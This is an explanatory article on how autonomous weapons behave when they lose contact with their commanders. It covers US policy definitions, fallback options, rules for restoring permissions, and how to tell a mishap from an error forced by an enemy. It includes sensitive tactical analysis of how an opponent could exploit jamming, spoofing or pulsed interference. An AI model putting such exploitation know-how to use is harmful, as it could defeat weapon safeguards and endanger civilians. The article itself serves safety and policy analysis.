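# How autonomous weapons fail after losing contact with their commander, and how to tell a mishap from an error forced by an enemy

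## What it means for an autonomous weapon to lose contact

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Navies have used simple ones for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. Newer designs fly, sail or drive far from their operators, who usually stay in contact with them by radio. That contact can fail because a hill blocks the signal, an antenna breaks, or an enemy jams the signal by transmitting noise over it. The weapon then runs on the orders and software it already carries, and nobody can change either until contact returns or the weapon stops.

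If a weapon that has lost contact with its commander attacks the wrong target, someone has to find out whether it failed on its own or an enemy caused the error. The damage can look the same either way, but the response should differ, because fixing a software fault does not stop an opponent who has learned how to trick the weapon. The commander, who decides what the weapon is for and answers for its use, is distinct from the operator, who runs it.

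### Kinds of weapon and kinds of control

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a US public debate in which people use the term to mean different things. A common starting point is the definition in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which most people cite as Directive 3000.09.

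The department counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". Israel's Harpy, for example, is a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that flies to an area, circles, and dives on an enemy radar when it detects the right kind of emissions. The people who launch it choose the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar.

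A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The American AMRAAM air-to-air missile is semi-autonomous when a pilot selects an aircraft and fires at it. The missile flies towards where that aircraft should be, taking updates from the launching jet on the way, and then switches on its own radar to home in. The department accepts such homing missiles as semi-autonomous only if tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the chosen target is the only one in the seeker's view when it turns on. The operator therefore still relies on a forecast of what will be in front of the missile some seconds later.

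The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on the phrase "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not every tank of a given model. An operator who tells a weapon to destroy six particular tanks on a road is using it semi-autonomously. If the operator tells it to destroy any tank of that model it comes across, it is an autonomous weapon, even if the airframe and software are identical.

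Operator-supervised weapons are a subclass of autonomous weapons. They select and engage targets without further input, but are designed to let an operator stop them before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Phalanx gun on many warships is an example. In automatic mode, it searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires, but sailors can order it to hold.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, sorts machines slightly differently, by what the human can do while the machine is running. With a human "in the loop", the machine performs a task, then waits for approval to continue. With a human "on the loop", it continues unless the human intervenes. With a human "out of the loop", it continues and the human can neither watch nor intervene in time. Scharre's example is a household thermostat running while the owner is away, who learns how it behaved only after returning.

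The two schemes classify a weapon differently once its link fails. The department goes by the weapon's design and intended use, which don't change in flight, while Scharre's categories depend on what the human can do at that moment. A supervised weapon that loses its link is therefore still "operator-supervised" to the department, but in Scharre's terms its human has gone from on the loop to out of it. The department normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, but it exempts several kinds of supervised weapon that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against attacking objects. That exemption seems reasonable for a gun on a crewed ship, a few metres from the sailors in charge of it, but supervision of a gun that protects an uncrewed boat over the horizon depends on the radio link.

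### What can fail, and what the commander loses with it

"Losing contact" can mean losing the orders sent to the weapon over a data link, the reports and video it sends back over that link, or satellite navigation. Any of these can fail while the others keep working. Satellite navigation is separate from the data link because the weapon works out its position from satellite signals that don't pass through the operator, but it often fails in the same places.

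| What fails | Can the commander see? | Correct? | Recall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to the weapon | Yes | No | No |
| Reports and video from it | No | Only blind | Can send the order, cannot confirm it |
| Both directions | No | No | No |
| Satellite navigation only | Yes, but the reported position may be wrong | Yes, if someone notices the error | Yes, though the weapon may not find its way back |

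The case in the first row is probably the most unpleasant for the operator, who watches the weapon line up on the wrong vehicle and cannot stop it. It is also quite likely, because jamming works on receivers. A jammer near the target is close to the weapon's receiver and far from the operator's, so it can block the operator's orders while the weapon's video still gets through.

In the second row, the operator can still transmit but can't tell what the weapon is doing or whether the last order arrived. A recall sent blind is usually harmless, but a correction such as "turn left" may not be, because its effect depends on where the weapon is now.

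Loss of satellite navigation is easier to miss. The weapon falls back on sensors that measure its own motion, and their errors grow with time. In spoofing, the enemy sends false satellite signals that the receiver accepts as real, so navigation appears to be working. An operator with a working video feed can compare the picture with a map and notice, for example, that a river is on the wrong side, but this check is impossible if the link is also down.

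Position matters because the main limits on an autonomous weapon are place and time. The Department of Defense requires these weapons to complete an engagement within the area and period the commander intended, and otherwise to break it off or get further input from an operator. A weapon that has lost contact can only break off. If it has left its area, its software must detect this before it can do so, and a wrong position estimate hides the error. In the meantime, the weapon follows its fallback behaviour, which is whatever its designers programmed it to do when the link is lost, such as fly home or carry on.

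In Scharre's account, people control an autonomous system by predicting how it will behave in the place where they use it and correcting it when the prediction turns out wrong. When the link is lost, they can no longer correct it, so control depends entirely on a prediction made before launch about a place that may have changed since. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on military and intelligence use of AI, defines controllability in nearly the same terms, as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. By that definition, a weapon is not controllable while it has no link in either direction, however good its software is.

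The longer a weapon is out of contact, the more harm it could do if it fails. Scharre calls the harm a system could do before anyone corrects it its damage potential, which grows with the hazard of the task and the time between the start of the failure and the correction. Suppose an armed uncrewed boat carries twenty rounds, can engage one target a minute, and starts to classify fishing boats as attack craft. If a supervisor needs three minutes to notice the error, understand it and send a stop order, the boat could make three wrong engagements. If the link is down for half an hour, it could make up to twenty before it runs out of ammunition. A Harpy can make only one wrong attack because it destroys itself in the process, but a force may launch many at once.

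### Brittleness

The prediction can be wrong even if the engineers did their job, because of what Scharre calls brittleness. A brittle system works well inside the conditions its makers expected and fails badly just outside them. Scharre traces both the reliability and the failures of automated systems to the fact that they "will do precisely what they are programmed to do". If an alarm clock is set to p.m. instead of a.m., it works as designed, but its owner oversleeps. A person can notice when an instruction no longer makes sense and do something else, which the clock can't do.

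When a weapon is out of contact, its order can become wrong even though every component works as designed. For example, an operator sends a weapon to attack vehicles on a bridge, and friendly troops take the bridge twenty minutes later. Without a link, no one can call off the weapon, so it arrives and attacks the friendly vehicles.

Some of Scharre's 2016 argument needs restating for target recognition that engineers train instead of writing by hand. To build a learned recogniser, they feed a neural network many labelled images of, say, tanks and trucks, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its labels match theirs. The core of the brittleness argument still holds. Training normally ends before launch, so the recogniser in flight is as fixed as any other program. It produces a label even for a scene unlike anything in its training images. A correct label doesn't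 help at the bridge either, because the vehicles there are still vehicles but the reason for attacking them has gone.

The phrase "precisely what they are programmed to do" is still literally true of a weapon that runs a trained network, but it wrongly suggests that someone could read the program and find out what the weapon will do. An engineer can often do that with hand-written rules, but has to test a trained network on examples, and learns where it stops working only near the examples tested. This makes it harder to predict what the weapon will do, and prediction is the only part of control that remains after the link is lost.

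The claim that machines have no common sense is more out of date. General-purpose AI models in 2026 can take context into account and point out that an instruction looks wrong. Scharre noted that a future general AI might adapt to new situations but would bring other, possibly worse, problems. It is doubtful that these abilities help weapons much yet. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as calling the most advanced models "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". This was one supplier's judgement of the models available at the time, made during a contract dispute, so it should not carry too much weight. The same paper adds that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any such model inside an autonomous weapon.

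The Department of Defense addresses brittleness partly by fixing software quickly. Testers must confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed with new data, and a weapon changed by machine learning must undergo further testing. Reprogramming helps between missions, but a weapon that has already lost contact keeps the software it left with.

### Failure, mishap and forced error

The department defines failure broadly, as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". Because a perceived loss is enough, a weapon that has gone silent but is working correctly can still count as a failure, since its operators can't tell that it is working. The word "intended" means the definition also covers the bridge case, where the weapon performed as designed but did what nobody wanted.

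An unintended engagement is a narrower category. It is the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack, including harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The department wants to reduce such engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job. It states that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which could be achieved by a weapon that never fires.

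The definition of failure also comes with a list of causes, which mixes human error, malfunctions and coding mistakes with enemy cyber-attacks, jamming, spoofing and decoys. "Communications degradation", the one entry that covers a lost link, could belong to either group, since both a mountain and a jammer can degrade communications. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, quoted a similar list from the first version of the directive in 2012. The White House's 2026 memorandum also groups technical malfunctions with adversarial attacks, under "AI incident response".

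A list that mixes mishaps with errors forced by an enemy is fine for a designer, because the weapon ought to withstand all of them. It is much less useful to someone explaining an incident or estimating how often more will happen, because an enemy, unlike a faulty part, picks when to attack and will try again if the attack worked.

A mishap is an unplanned harmful event that no enemy action caused. A forced error is a wrong action by the weapon that an enemy's action did cause. Suppose a weapon has orders to attack any air-defence radar inside a marked area, and it loses its link to its commander. If a coding mistake shifts the area's boundary by eight kilometres and the weapon destroys a friendly radar, that is a mishap. If the code is sound but an enemy transmitter spoofs the satellite signals, so that the weapon miscalculates its position by eight kilometres and destroys the same radar,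 that is a forced error. Many real cases would be less clear, such as when an enemy cuts the weapon's link and an old bug then leads it to attack the wrong target, and those need a fuller test of cause.

The Department of Defense uses the word "mishap" once in its definitions, in a passage about safety rules, but doesn't define it. It has no term for an error forced by an enemy. Its closest phrase, which recurs, is "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system", which describes the enemy's action but not the weapon's error.

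Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, warned the defense secretary that foreign adversaries might deliberately trigger incidents by manipulating weapons fielded in a hurry. He reasoned that after a strike on an ally or on civilians in a host country, the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights there. If that is right, an enemy has a motive to force an error even when the strike gains nothing on the battlefield.

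### Where the directive stands

Gallego was writing a week after President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive. Trump signed the memorandum, NSPM-11, on June 5, 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It requires the secretary to issue an updated directive within 90 days and then review it every year, though accounts from that summer often describe this as a 90-day review. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never before been on a fixed revision cycle.

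Ninety days after the signature was September 3, which matches the early September deadline in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A limited search up to early December 2026 found no updated text. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a version that has not circulated. The January 25, 2023 version is therefore the latest available to quote, and its definitions could already be out of date.

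The memorandum's goals are in tension. The White House wants "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" removed, but it also wants military AI to be reliable, robust and controllable. Robustness here explicitly includes performance "outside intended operating conditions", which is nearly the opposite of brittleness. Gallego doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse how the changes would affect the risks, and asked for answers by June 26.

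CSIS argues that the directive should treat the software chain that finds and assigns targets as a weapon system in its own right. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill on June 10 with rules that stress human judgment and ultimate human responsibility, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

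The central definition has changed little. In 2012 an autonomous weapon was one that could select and engage targets without further intervention "by a human operator". By 2023 the department had dropped the word "human", but it still defines an operator as a person.

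## Choosing what the weapon does when contact is lost and when it returns

Someone has to set a weapon's fallback behaviour before launch. The weapon can return, circle and wait, land or ditch, disarm or destroy itself, continue to a target the operator has already selected, or keep searching for targets. Designers can also put these in sequence, so that a drone circles for five minutes and then flies home.

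They also have to decide when contact counts as lost. Radio links often drop out for a second or two, for example when an aircraft banks and its wing comes between the antenna and the ground station. If the fallback starts after one missed message, the weapon will keep abandoning its mission because of brief dropouts. If it starts after a full minute, a supervised weapon could attack something during that minute while its supervisor wrongly believes that a stop order would get through. One solution is to use separate timers, so that the weapon loses permission to attack almost at once but changes course only after a longer silence.

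The weapon's software can detect that messages have stopped, but often can't determine why. Heavy noise on the channel suggests a jammer, while a slowly fading signal suggests distance or a hill. Neither sign is conclusive, so the commander needs a fallback that is acceptable whether or not the enemy is jamming the link.

### Breaking off the attack

Returning suits a reusable weapon that has enough fuel and can still navigate. It saves the aircraft, its munitions and the recordings that investigators will want if something went wrong. It fails when home is no longer a good place to go. For example, a drone launched from a ship that has since sailed twenty kilometres will head for empty sea unless its software allows for the ship's movement. If satellite navigation failed along with the link, the drone may miss its base. An enemy who knows that a weapon returns home when it loses its link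 can protect a target just by jamming the link, and may be able to follow the weapon back to the people who launched it.

People guarding a base also have to tell returning drones from attackers. On January 28, 2024, an enemy drone hit Tower 22, a US base in Jordan, killing three American soldiers and wounding dozens of people. According to two anonymous US officials cited in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024), the enemy drone came in low while an American drone was returning. They said nobody tried to shoot it down, possibly because defenders mistook it for the American drone.

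The officials spoke a day after the attack and called their account preliminary. Press reports soon afterwards described a different early assessment, that the attacking drone had probably flown too low for the base to detect. Tower 22 is therefore better evidence that people find such a mix-up plausible than that one happened. The officials also did not say that the American drone had lost contact. A drone that had lost contact would be harder to handle, because it could return at an unplanned time and nobody could tell it to wait outside the base's defences.

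If the outage is likely to be short, circling is often better than going home. Climbing at the same time may restore the line of sight over a hill. The main drawback is fuel use. Suppose a drone has fuel for 60 minutes, is 35 minutes from home and must land with 10 minutes in reserve. It can circle for 15 minutes. If the software doesn't track this limit, the drone will keep circling until it has too little fuel to return safely, and an enemy can cause this by jamming the link for just over 15 minutes. An aircraft flying the same circle is also fairly easy to shoot down. Returning to the last place where the link worked and waiting there may help, since circling where the link failed can keep the drone inside the jammed area.

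Landing, or ditching in water, makes sense when the weapon can't reach home and the surface below is probably empty. Even with a good terrain map, though, a drone may be unable to tell that a field is full of people. After it lands, its warhead is still on board and anyone can walk up to it. The equivalent for a ground vehicle or a boat is to stop, which is simple, but the vehicle may block a road or the boat may drift into a shipping lane.

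An enemy can then use a jammer to collect weapons in working order, with their radios and target-recognition software. The Department of Defense requires anti-tamper mechanisms suited to the consequences of outside interference. These can limit what the enemy learns from a captured weapon, but the enemy still has the warhead.

Disarming prevents the warhead from exploding, for instance by moving its fuze back to a safe position. Self-destruction detonates it, preferably somewhere harmless. Either can suit a single-use weapon. However, a disarmed drone still falls with a battery or fuel on board, and a self-destruct charge set off over a street can injure or kill people below. If the mechanism fails, people may approach a live weapon because they believe it is safe. A mechanism that triggers too readily is also a risk. If fifty weapons destroy themselves after two minutes without contact,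 an enemy can eliminate all fifty by jamming them for two minutes.

### Carrying on with the attack

The other two behaviours deny the enemy that easy win. Continuing to a target the operator has already selected is a common answer to jamming, because jammers often protect the target and cut the link just as the drone gets close. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Auterion's Skynode S flight computer uses computer vision to keep an attack drone on its target after the link fails. In tests, the drones hit their targets every time. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, compared the level of automation with that of a fire-and-forget missile, since a human still sets the target.

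A perfect hit rate shows that the drone reached the object the operator chose, but not that the object was still worth attacking. That depends mostly on how much time has passed since the choice. A tank chosen twenty seconds before impact is very likely to be the same tank in the same hands, but after twenty minutes the situation may have changed as much as it did at the bridge that friendly troops took. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from CSIS, found that AI helped with particular functions, such as the last stretch of navigation, and that the systems typically did not find, select and engage targets by themselves. This keeps the time between the human decision and the strike fairly short.

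The weapon can also lose sight of its target. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes how the Swedish company's software handles this. The drone stores the target's last estimated position, the time of the sighting and the detection's confidence score. It flies to that position while searching for the target with its camera, and steers towards the target again if a new detection passes a confidence threshold. In field tests, the position estimates settled to within one or two metres of the true position.

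That precision applies only to the moment of the sighting. After half a minute, a vehicle driving at 10 metres a second could be anywhere within 300 metres, a circle of about 0.28 square kilometres. If a similar vehicle is in that circle, the drone may find that one first. Because the drone stores the time of the sighting, designers can make it give up once the sighting is too old for the kind of target involved.

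A second feature matters even more when the link is lost. The software keeps scoring everything the drone detects and can switch to a higher-scoring target in mid-flight without operator input. With this feature on, a weapon that is supposed to continue to a selected target is still searching for others. A commander who wants it only to continue to the selected target has to make sure that the software locks the operator's choice when the link fails.

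An enemy who knows that a drone will continue to its selected target after losing contact also knows that jamming is useless once the operator has selected a target. The enemy would have to jam before then or block the drone's view with smoke.

Letting the weapon continue searching gives it the widest permission. This is easiest to justify when the targets are distinctive, little else in the area resembles them, and the search ends after a set time. Harpy's search for radar emissions comes close to meeting these conditions, at least over open sea. A search for "military trucks" on a road that farmers also use is harder to justify because the weapon could repeat the same misclassification, like the armed boat that mistook fishing boats for attack craft.

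Russia may already use weapons that pick their own final target. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian report that draws on The New York Times, describes a small winged drone that was heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6 when it crashed into a wall. Its debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined this wreck and others, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the drone's final target. This is one side's claim about its enemy's weapon, and it doesn't establish whether the drone had lost its link or whether the choice of target contributed to the deaths.

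If an enemy knows that a weapon will keep searching after it loses contact, they can infer that jamming won't save the target. But jamming still prevents the operator from correcting the weapon's mistakes, so the enemy has more reason to cause them, for example with decoys.

An enemy can exploit any of these behaviours more easily once it can predict them. A force could vary them, so that some drones in a group return and others continue, but friendly units also need to predict what a drone will do. A base commander who doesn't know whether a silent drone is coming home or looking for targets has good reason to shoot it down. It is probably better to vary the behaviour by phase of flight, following rules that friendly units know in advance. A drone that loses contact before crossing the front line would return, one whose operator has already selected a target would continue, and one that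 has already attacked would return or self-destruct.

### The rules on lost control

States agreed on rules for weapons that were out of control long before weapons had software. The 1907 Hague Convention VIII, on naval mines, prohibited unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stopped controlling them. It also required anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes to become harmless once they had missed. A drifting contact mine threatens all shipping because it explodes against any ship that touches it, so the treaty limited how long that threat could last.

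The principle suits autonomous weapons better than the one-hour limit does, because a weapon flying at 20 metres a second, the airspeed Scaleout gives for its drone, covers 72 kilometres in an hour. Unlike a mine, however, a drone can leave the area. An equivalent rule for drones might therefore set a much shorter time limit and allow the weapon either to leave or to disarm.

The first version of the US directive on autonomy in weapons, from 2012, had a rule about lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. Designers had to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised human operator had not already selected. For example, if an operator sent an armed drone against six particular tanks and the link failed after it had destroyed two, the drone could still attack the other four, but not a seventh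 that appeared.

The 2023 text omits this clause. It mentions degraded communications only in its list of causes of failure, and does not specify what a semi-autonomous weapon must do when its link fails. Its definitions preserve part of the old rule. A drone designed to attack the seventh tank when it loses contact has a mode in which it selects its own targets, so it is no longer purely semi-autonomous. The Department of Defense requires senior review for weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes unless another exemption applies. Under the 2012 text, a designer could not build that behaviour and keep the semi-autonomous label. The same is true under the 2023 text, but a reader has to work it out from two definitions and an exemption, and a programme office in a hurry could miss it.

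Under the current rule, a weapon must stop or ask the operator when it can't finish an engagement within its commander's limits. The rule covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon that loses contact can carry on if it is still within all its limits. Losing contact triggers the rule only if the commander has made a working link one of those limits.

This is a reasonable choice for a Harpy, which nobody expects to communicate with after launch, but less so for a weapon whose safety case assumes a supervisor. The department doesn't specify what an operator-supervised weapon should do when its operator can't intervene.

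The stop-or-ask rule is at least hard to waive. In cases of urgent military need, senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the special reviews for autonomous weapons. A waiver could remove the rule as a criterion for those reviews, but the rule is also in the general policy that covers every such weapon, and the waiver provision does not apply to that policy.

The directive excludes mines without defining them, and some fallback behaviours make other weapons act much like mines. For example, a drone might lose contact, land beside a road and wait with a live warhead for a vehicle to pass. Whoever chooses "land" as the fallback should specify whether the weapon's sensors and fuze stay on.

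### What a boundary on a map can do

The current rule depends on limits, so it matters a great deal how well a weapon keeps to them. In January 2026 a small drone flew over a test range in Sweden, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported the test that September and said the drone relied on a map drawn by humans. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), which retells that report in Ukrainian, adds that people set the mission's parameters and launched the drone. A pilot stood by but did not intervene.

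Because the link stayed up throughout, the test showed a drone choosing and attacking a target without help, but not what it would do after a real loss of contact. Scaleout, which supplied the AI, has published an account of tests in Sweden that winter, in which a drone pursued targets with no operator input and no outside computing. Scaleout names a different drone and different kinds of target, so its account may concern another flight. The company explains the scoring of targets at some length but doesn't mention a geographic limit.

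A boundary can limit where the weapon attacks even without a link, because the map is on board. If the weapon's position estimate is correct and its software checks the boundary before each attack, the weapon can't attack a village ten kilometres outside it. The commander can also inspect the area before launch, which is impossible for a weapon that may go anywhere.

Confining the weapon to an area the commander has inspected does not make it choose correctly inside that area. If it ranks the objects in view and the only ones are a tractor and a school bus, one of them will come first, and only a minimum score or a human can stop the attack. The commander's inspection also goes out of date. Imagine a square two kilometres on each side, crossed by a road that carries one civilian vehicle a minute at 60 kilometres an hour. Each vehicle takes two minutes to cross, so about two are in the square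 at any time, and the commander may well judge it nearly empty. Over half an hour, though, 30 vehicles enter. If the recogniser mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a target, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in that half hour is about 26 percent.

The boundary's reliability also depends on how accurately the weapon can estimate its position. Suppose satellite navigation fails and the position error grows by up to 10 metres a minute. After 30 minutes, the weapon could be 300 metres from its estimated position. To be sure of staying inside the boundary, it would have to keep its estimated position at least 300 metres from every edge. This would reduce the two-kilometre square to a 1.4-kilometre square, with about half the area. A designer can easily program the margin to grow with the error, but it works only if the software detects that the position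 estimate is unreliable. Spoofed satellite signals can produce a wrong position without triggering the margin.

### When contact returns

The weapon has to change its behaviour again when contact returns, and this can go wrong even if everything went well until then. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, analyses the problem in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The essay centres on the permission state, the set of actions that a weapon's software may carry out at a given moment without fresh human input. The permission state is an engineering setting, while legal authority stays with the commander and the operator.

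Each action in the set should depend on stated evidence, which reviewers can examine before anyone fields the weapon. For an invented loitering munition (a drone that waits in the air for a target and then dives on it), the conditions might look like this:

| Action | What must hold for the software to allow it |
|---|---|
| Fly to a holding area | A rough position estimate |
| Search and track | A working camera |
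| Attack the target the operator selected | An unbroken track since selection, and a reliable position inside the boundary |
| Attack a target the weapon found itself | A clear identification, a reliable position inside the boundary and a live link |

If the link drops, this weapon loses only the last permission. If its position then becomes unreliable, it also loses the third, because the software can no longer confirm that the target is inside the boundary. It can still search, track and fly to the holding area.

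Oktenli's rule for moving between these states is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." One reason for the difference is that a weapon that gives up a permission unnecessarily may miss a target, which can be serious, but one that regains a permission wrongly may kill someone.

One clean reading may also not outweigh many bad ones. Suppose that after thirty seconds of bad readings, there is a 95 percent chance that interference is continuing. Suppose too that a reading comes out clean 20 percent of the time during interference and 99 percent of the time without it. By Bayes' rule, one clean reading lowers the chance of interference only to about 79 percent. More clean readings would lower it much further if they were independent, but readings taken a fraction of a second apart usually aren't.

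If designers ignore this, a weapon can switch rapidly between states, which Oktenli calls permission flapping. A thermostat has the same problem if it turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above 20, because it keeps switching while the room hovers around that temperature. The usual fix is to turn the heating on at 19 and off at 21, so that the temperature has to change by two degrees to reverse the last switch.

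A weapon that needs a live link to fire might get a good signal for only 2 seconds in every 10. Under a one-threshold rule, which lets the weapon fire whenever the signal is good, it would regain permission to fire six times a minute, for 12 seconds in all. If releasing a munition takes one second, any of those six openings is long enough. If permission instead returned only after 15 unbroken seconds of good signal, the weapon would never regain it, because the count would go back to zero each time the signal dropped after 2 seconds.

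The good seconds must be unbroken. If the software added up separate ones, it would count 14 after seven openings and restore permission one second into the eighth, 71 seconds after the first opening began.

An enemy could produce this pattern by pulsing a jammer, but a drone could also produce it by circling behind a ridge and coming into view of the ground station for 2 seconds on each turn. A wrong shot during one of these brief contacts would be a forced error if jamming caused the pattern and a mishap if the flight path did, although the weapon's record of its link might look identical. The 15-second rule protects against both without requiring anyone to identify the cause.

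A waiting period that seems modest on a good link can keep the weapon out of action on a poor one, even with no enemy involved. If brief dropouts happen at random, with an average of *m* seconds between them, and the weapon needs *T* seconds of unbroken contact, the average wait is *m*(e^(*T*/*m*) − 1). With *T* at 15 seconds and a dropout every 30 seconds on average, the weapon waits about 20 seconds. If dropouts come every 5 seconds, the average wait is about 95 seconds, and if they come every 3 seconds, it is more than seven minutes.

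No single waiting time is therefore right for every weapon. A ship's gun facing a missile that flies at 300 metres a second can't wait 15 seconds, because the missile would cover 4.5 kilometres in that time. A loitering munition near civilians can probably wait much longer. Oktenli proposes that the required evidence vary with the weapon and the mission, and that persistence be only one part of it. This seems necessary, because an enemy who knows the 15-second rule can stop jamming for 16 seconds to make the weapon regain permission at a bad moment. Independent evidence, such as a second sensor's reading or fresh input from the operator, is harder for an enemy to arrange.

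Requiring fresh input from the operator also deals with outdated orders. Suppose the operator approved an attack on a truck at 14:02, the link failed at 14:03, and it returned at 14:09. The approval was based on a particular track of that truck. Oktenli argues that if the track, the navigation solution or the software version has changed since, the approval should lapse, so the operator would have to look again.

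The operator also has to be careful when contact returns, because the first data to arrive may be old. Scaleout's drones store their detections during an outage and send them when the link comes back. A vehicle that appears on the operator's map at 14:09 may have been detected at 14:04. If the display doesn't show the age of each sighting, the operator could renew approval based on an outdated one.

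The Department of Defense already has some terms for rules like these. It calls the variable that reflects a system's status its operating state, and uses a "state transition matrix" to describe how the system can move from one state to another. Changing that matrix may require new operational tests of the whole system. Shortening the recovery time from 15 seconds to 5 would arguably count as such a change, even though a programmer might do it by editing one number.

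### Whether jamming would create a safe zone

If a weapon's permissions narrow when it loses evidence, an enemy could stay safe from attack by jamming continuously. Oktenli raises this objection and answers that leaving the permissions unchanged would not defeat the jamming. It "simply converts uncertainty into permission," because the enemy is already attacking the weapon's navigation and sensors as well as its link, and a weapon that keeps full permission would attack on worse evidence.

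A more practical step is to plan what the weapon can still usefully do without contact. It might keep a track, move to a better position or relay data. It could also be allowed to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, while other kinds would need outside confirmation. Sensor agreement might be enough for an air-defence radar if the weapon detects both its image and its transmissions, while a truck in a town might need outside confirmation. Continuous jamming would then prevent an attack on the truck but not on the radar.

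So the reply shrinks the safe zone but doesn't eliminate it. If every target needs outside confirmation, a jammer protects whatever is next to it, and a commander who accepts slow recovery has to accept that some targets will escape. Those targets can be reached in other ways. A wire-guided munition has no radio link to jam, and a jammer that runs continuously reveals its position by transmitting. Oktenli points out that intermittent interference can take fewer resources and be harder to locate. If the weapon follows a one-threshold rule, the enemy could also use intermittent interference to control when it is allowed to fire. Slow recovery prevents this and leaves the enemy with continuous jamming, which is easier to locate.

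## How a weapon out of contact fails without an enemy

A weapon that loses its link behind a hill can attack the wrong target with no enemy involved. Its order may have gone out of date, its recognition software may mislabel objects in the camera image, or its position estimate may be wrong. The fallback software may also be faulty, or the weapon may fail to stop when it should. These failures usually leave different traces in the weapon's records and wreckage.

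### Orders that go out of date

Suppose an operator sends a loitering munition to attack some artillery at 14:00. The link fails at 14:03, a ceasefire begins at 14:10, and the munition destroys the guns at 14:20. It navigated accurately, identified the guns correctly, stayed inside its boundary and detonated as designed. Engineers who took apart an identical munition would find nothing to repair. As with the bridge that friendly troops had taken, the attack went wrong because the order was out of date.

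Commanders often know in advance when a ceasefire will start, so they can load an expiry time before launch, and the weapon then needs only a working clock to stop on time. This doesn't work for a surrender, which has no set hour, and a recogniser trained to find guns will still find them when the crew is standing beside them with their hands up. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers surrendered to a drone from the battleship USS Wisconsin. The surrender worked because people on the ship were watching the drone's video, which they couldn't have done if the link had been down.

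The target may not change when civilians arrive. A fuel depot that was empty at 14:00 may have thirty people sheltering in it by 14:15. The operator approved the attack expecting nobody to be there, and the weapon can't check whether anyone is there unless its designers gave it a sensor and a rule for doing so.

In all three cases the weapon's records show a normal attack. The error appears only when someone compares those records with information from elsewhere, such as the time headquarters announced the ceasefire. The commander may know about this kind of failure before the weapon strikes, which is unusual when contact has been lost. At 14:10 they know that the order is void and that a munition launched under it is still flying. They can't recall the munition, but they may have ten minutes to warn whoever is near the guns.

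### Targets in unfamiliar conditions

A recogniser trained on summer photographs has learned whatever separated tanks from tractors in those photographs, which may include the contrast between dark paint and grass as well as the shape of a turret. When snow covers the fields and softens the outline of every vehicle, the recogniser still produces a label. If it labels a tractor as a tank, the score passes the threshold and the position is inside the boundary, the software permits the attack, even though an operator with a live picture might have recognised the tractor.

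Arthur Holland Michel studied this gap between training data and battlefield data for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, which covers his study, gives the example of a camera trained in desert glare that misreads a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning. It also describes an October 2020 demonstration in which a sensor company executive presented software that could supposedly distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. One clip can't show how often such errors happen, but the company presumably chose this footage for its sales presentation.

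A high confidence score gives limited protection against misidentification. Scharre describes an experiment in which neural networks that generally identified objects as well as people do assigned confidence scores above 99.6 percent to images that looked to people like static or wavy lines. The researchers deliberately generated these images, so a weapon is unlikely to meet one by chance. But the result means a designer can't use the score to tell whether a scene resembles the training data.

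There may therefore be no warning during the flight. Afterwards, the records contain a wrong label with an ordinary-looking score, and the same software will probably make the same mistake again if engineers feed it the recorded images. A loose connector would be unlikely to cause the same error so consistently. Over many flights, these mistakes should also cluster in particular conditions, such as fog or low sun, though investigators can't see that pattern from a single incident.

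### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Some of the best-documented misidentifications come from a weapon with a crew, the Patriot. This American air-defence system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

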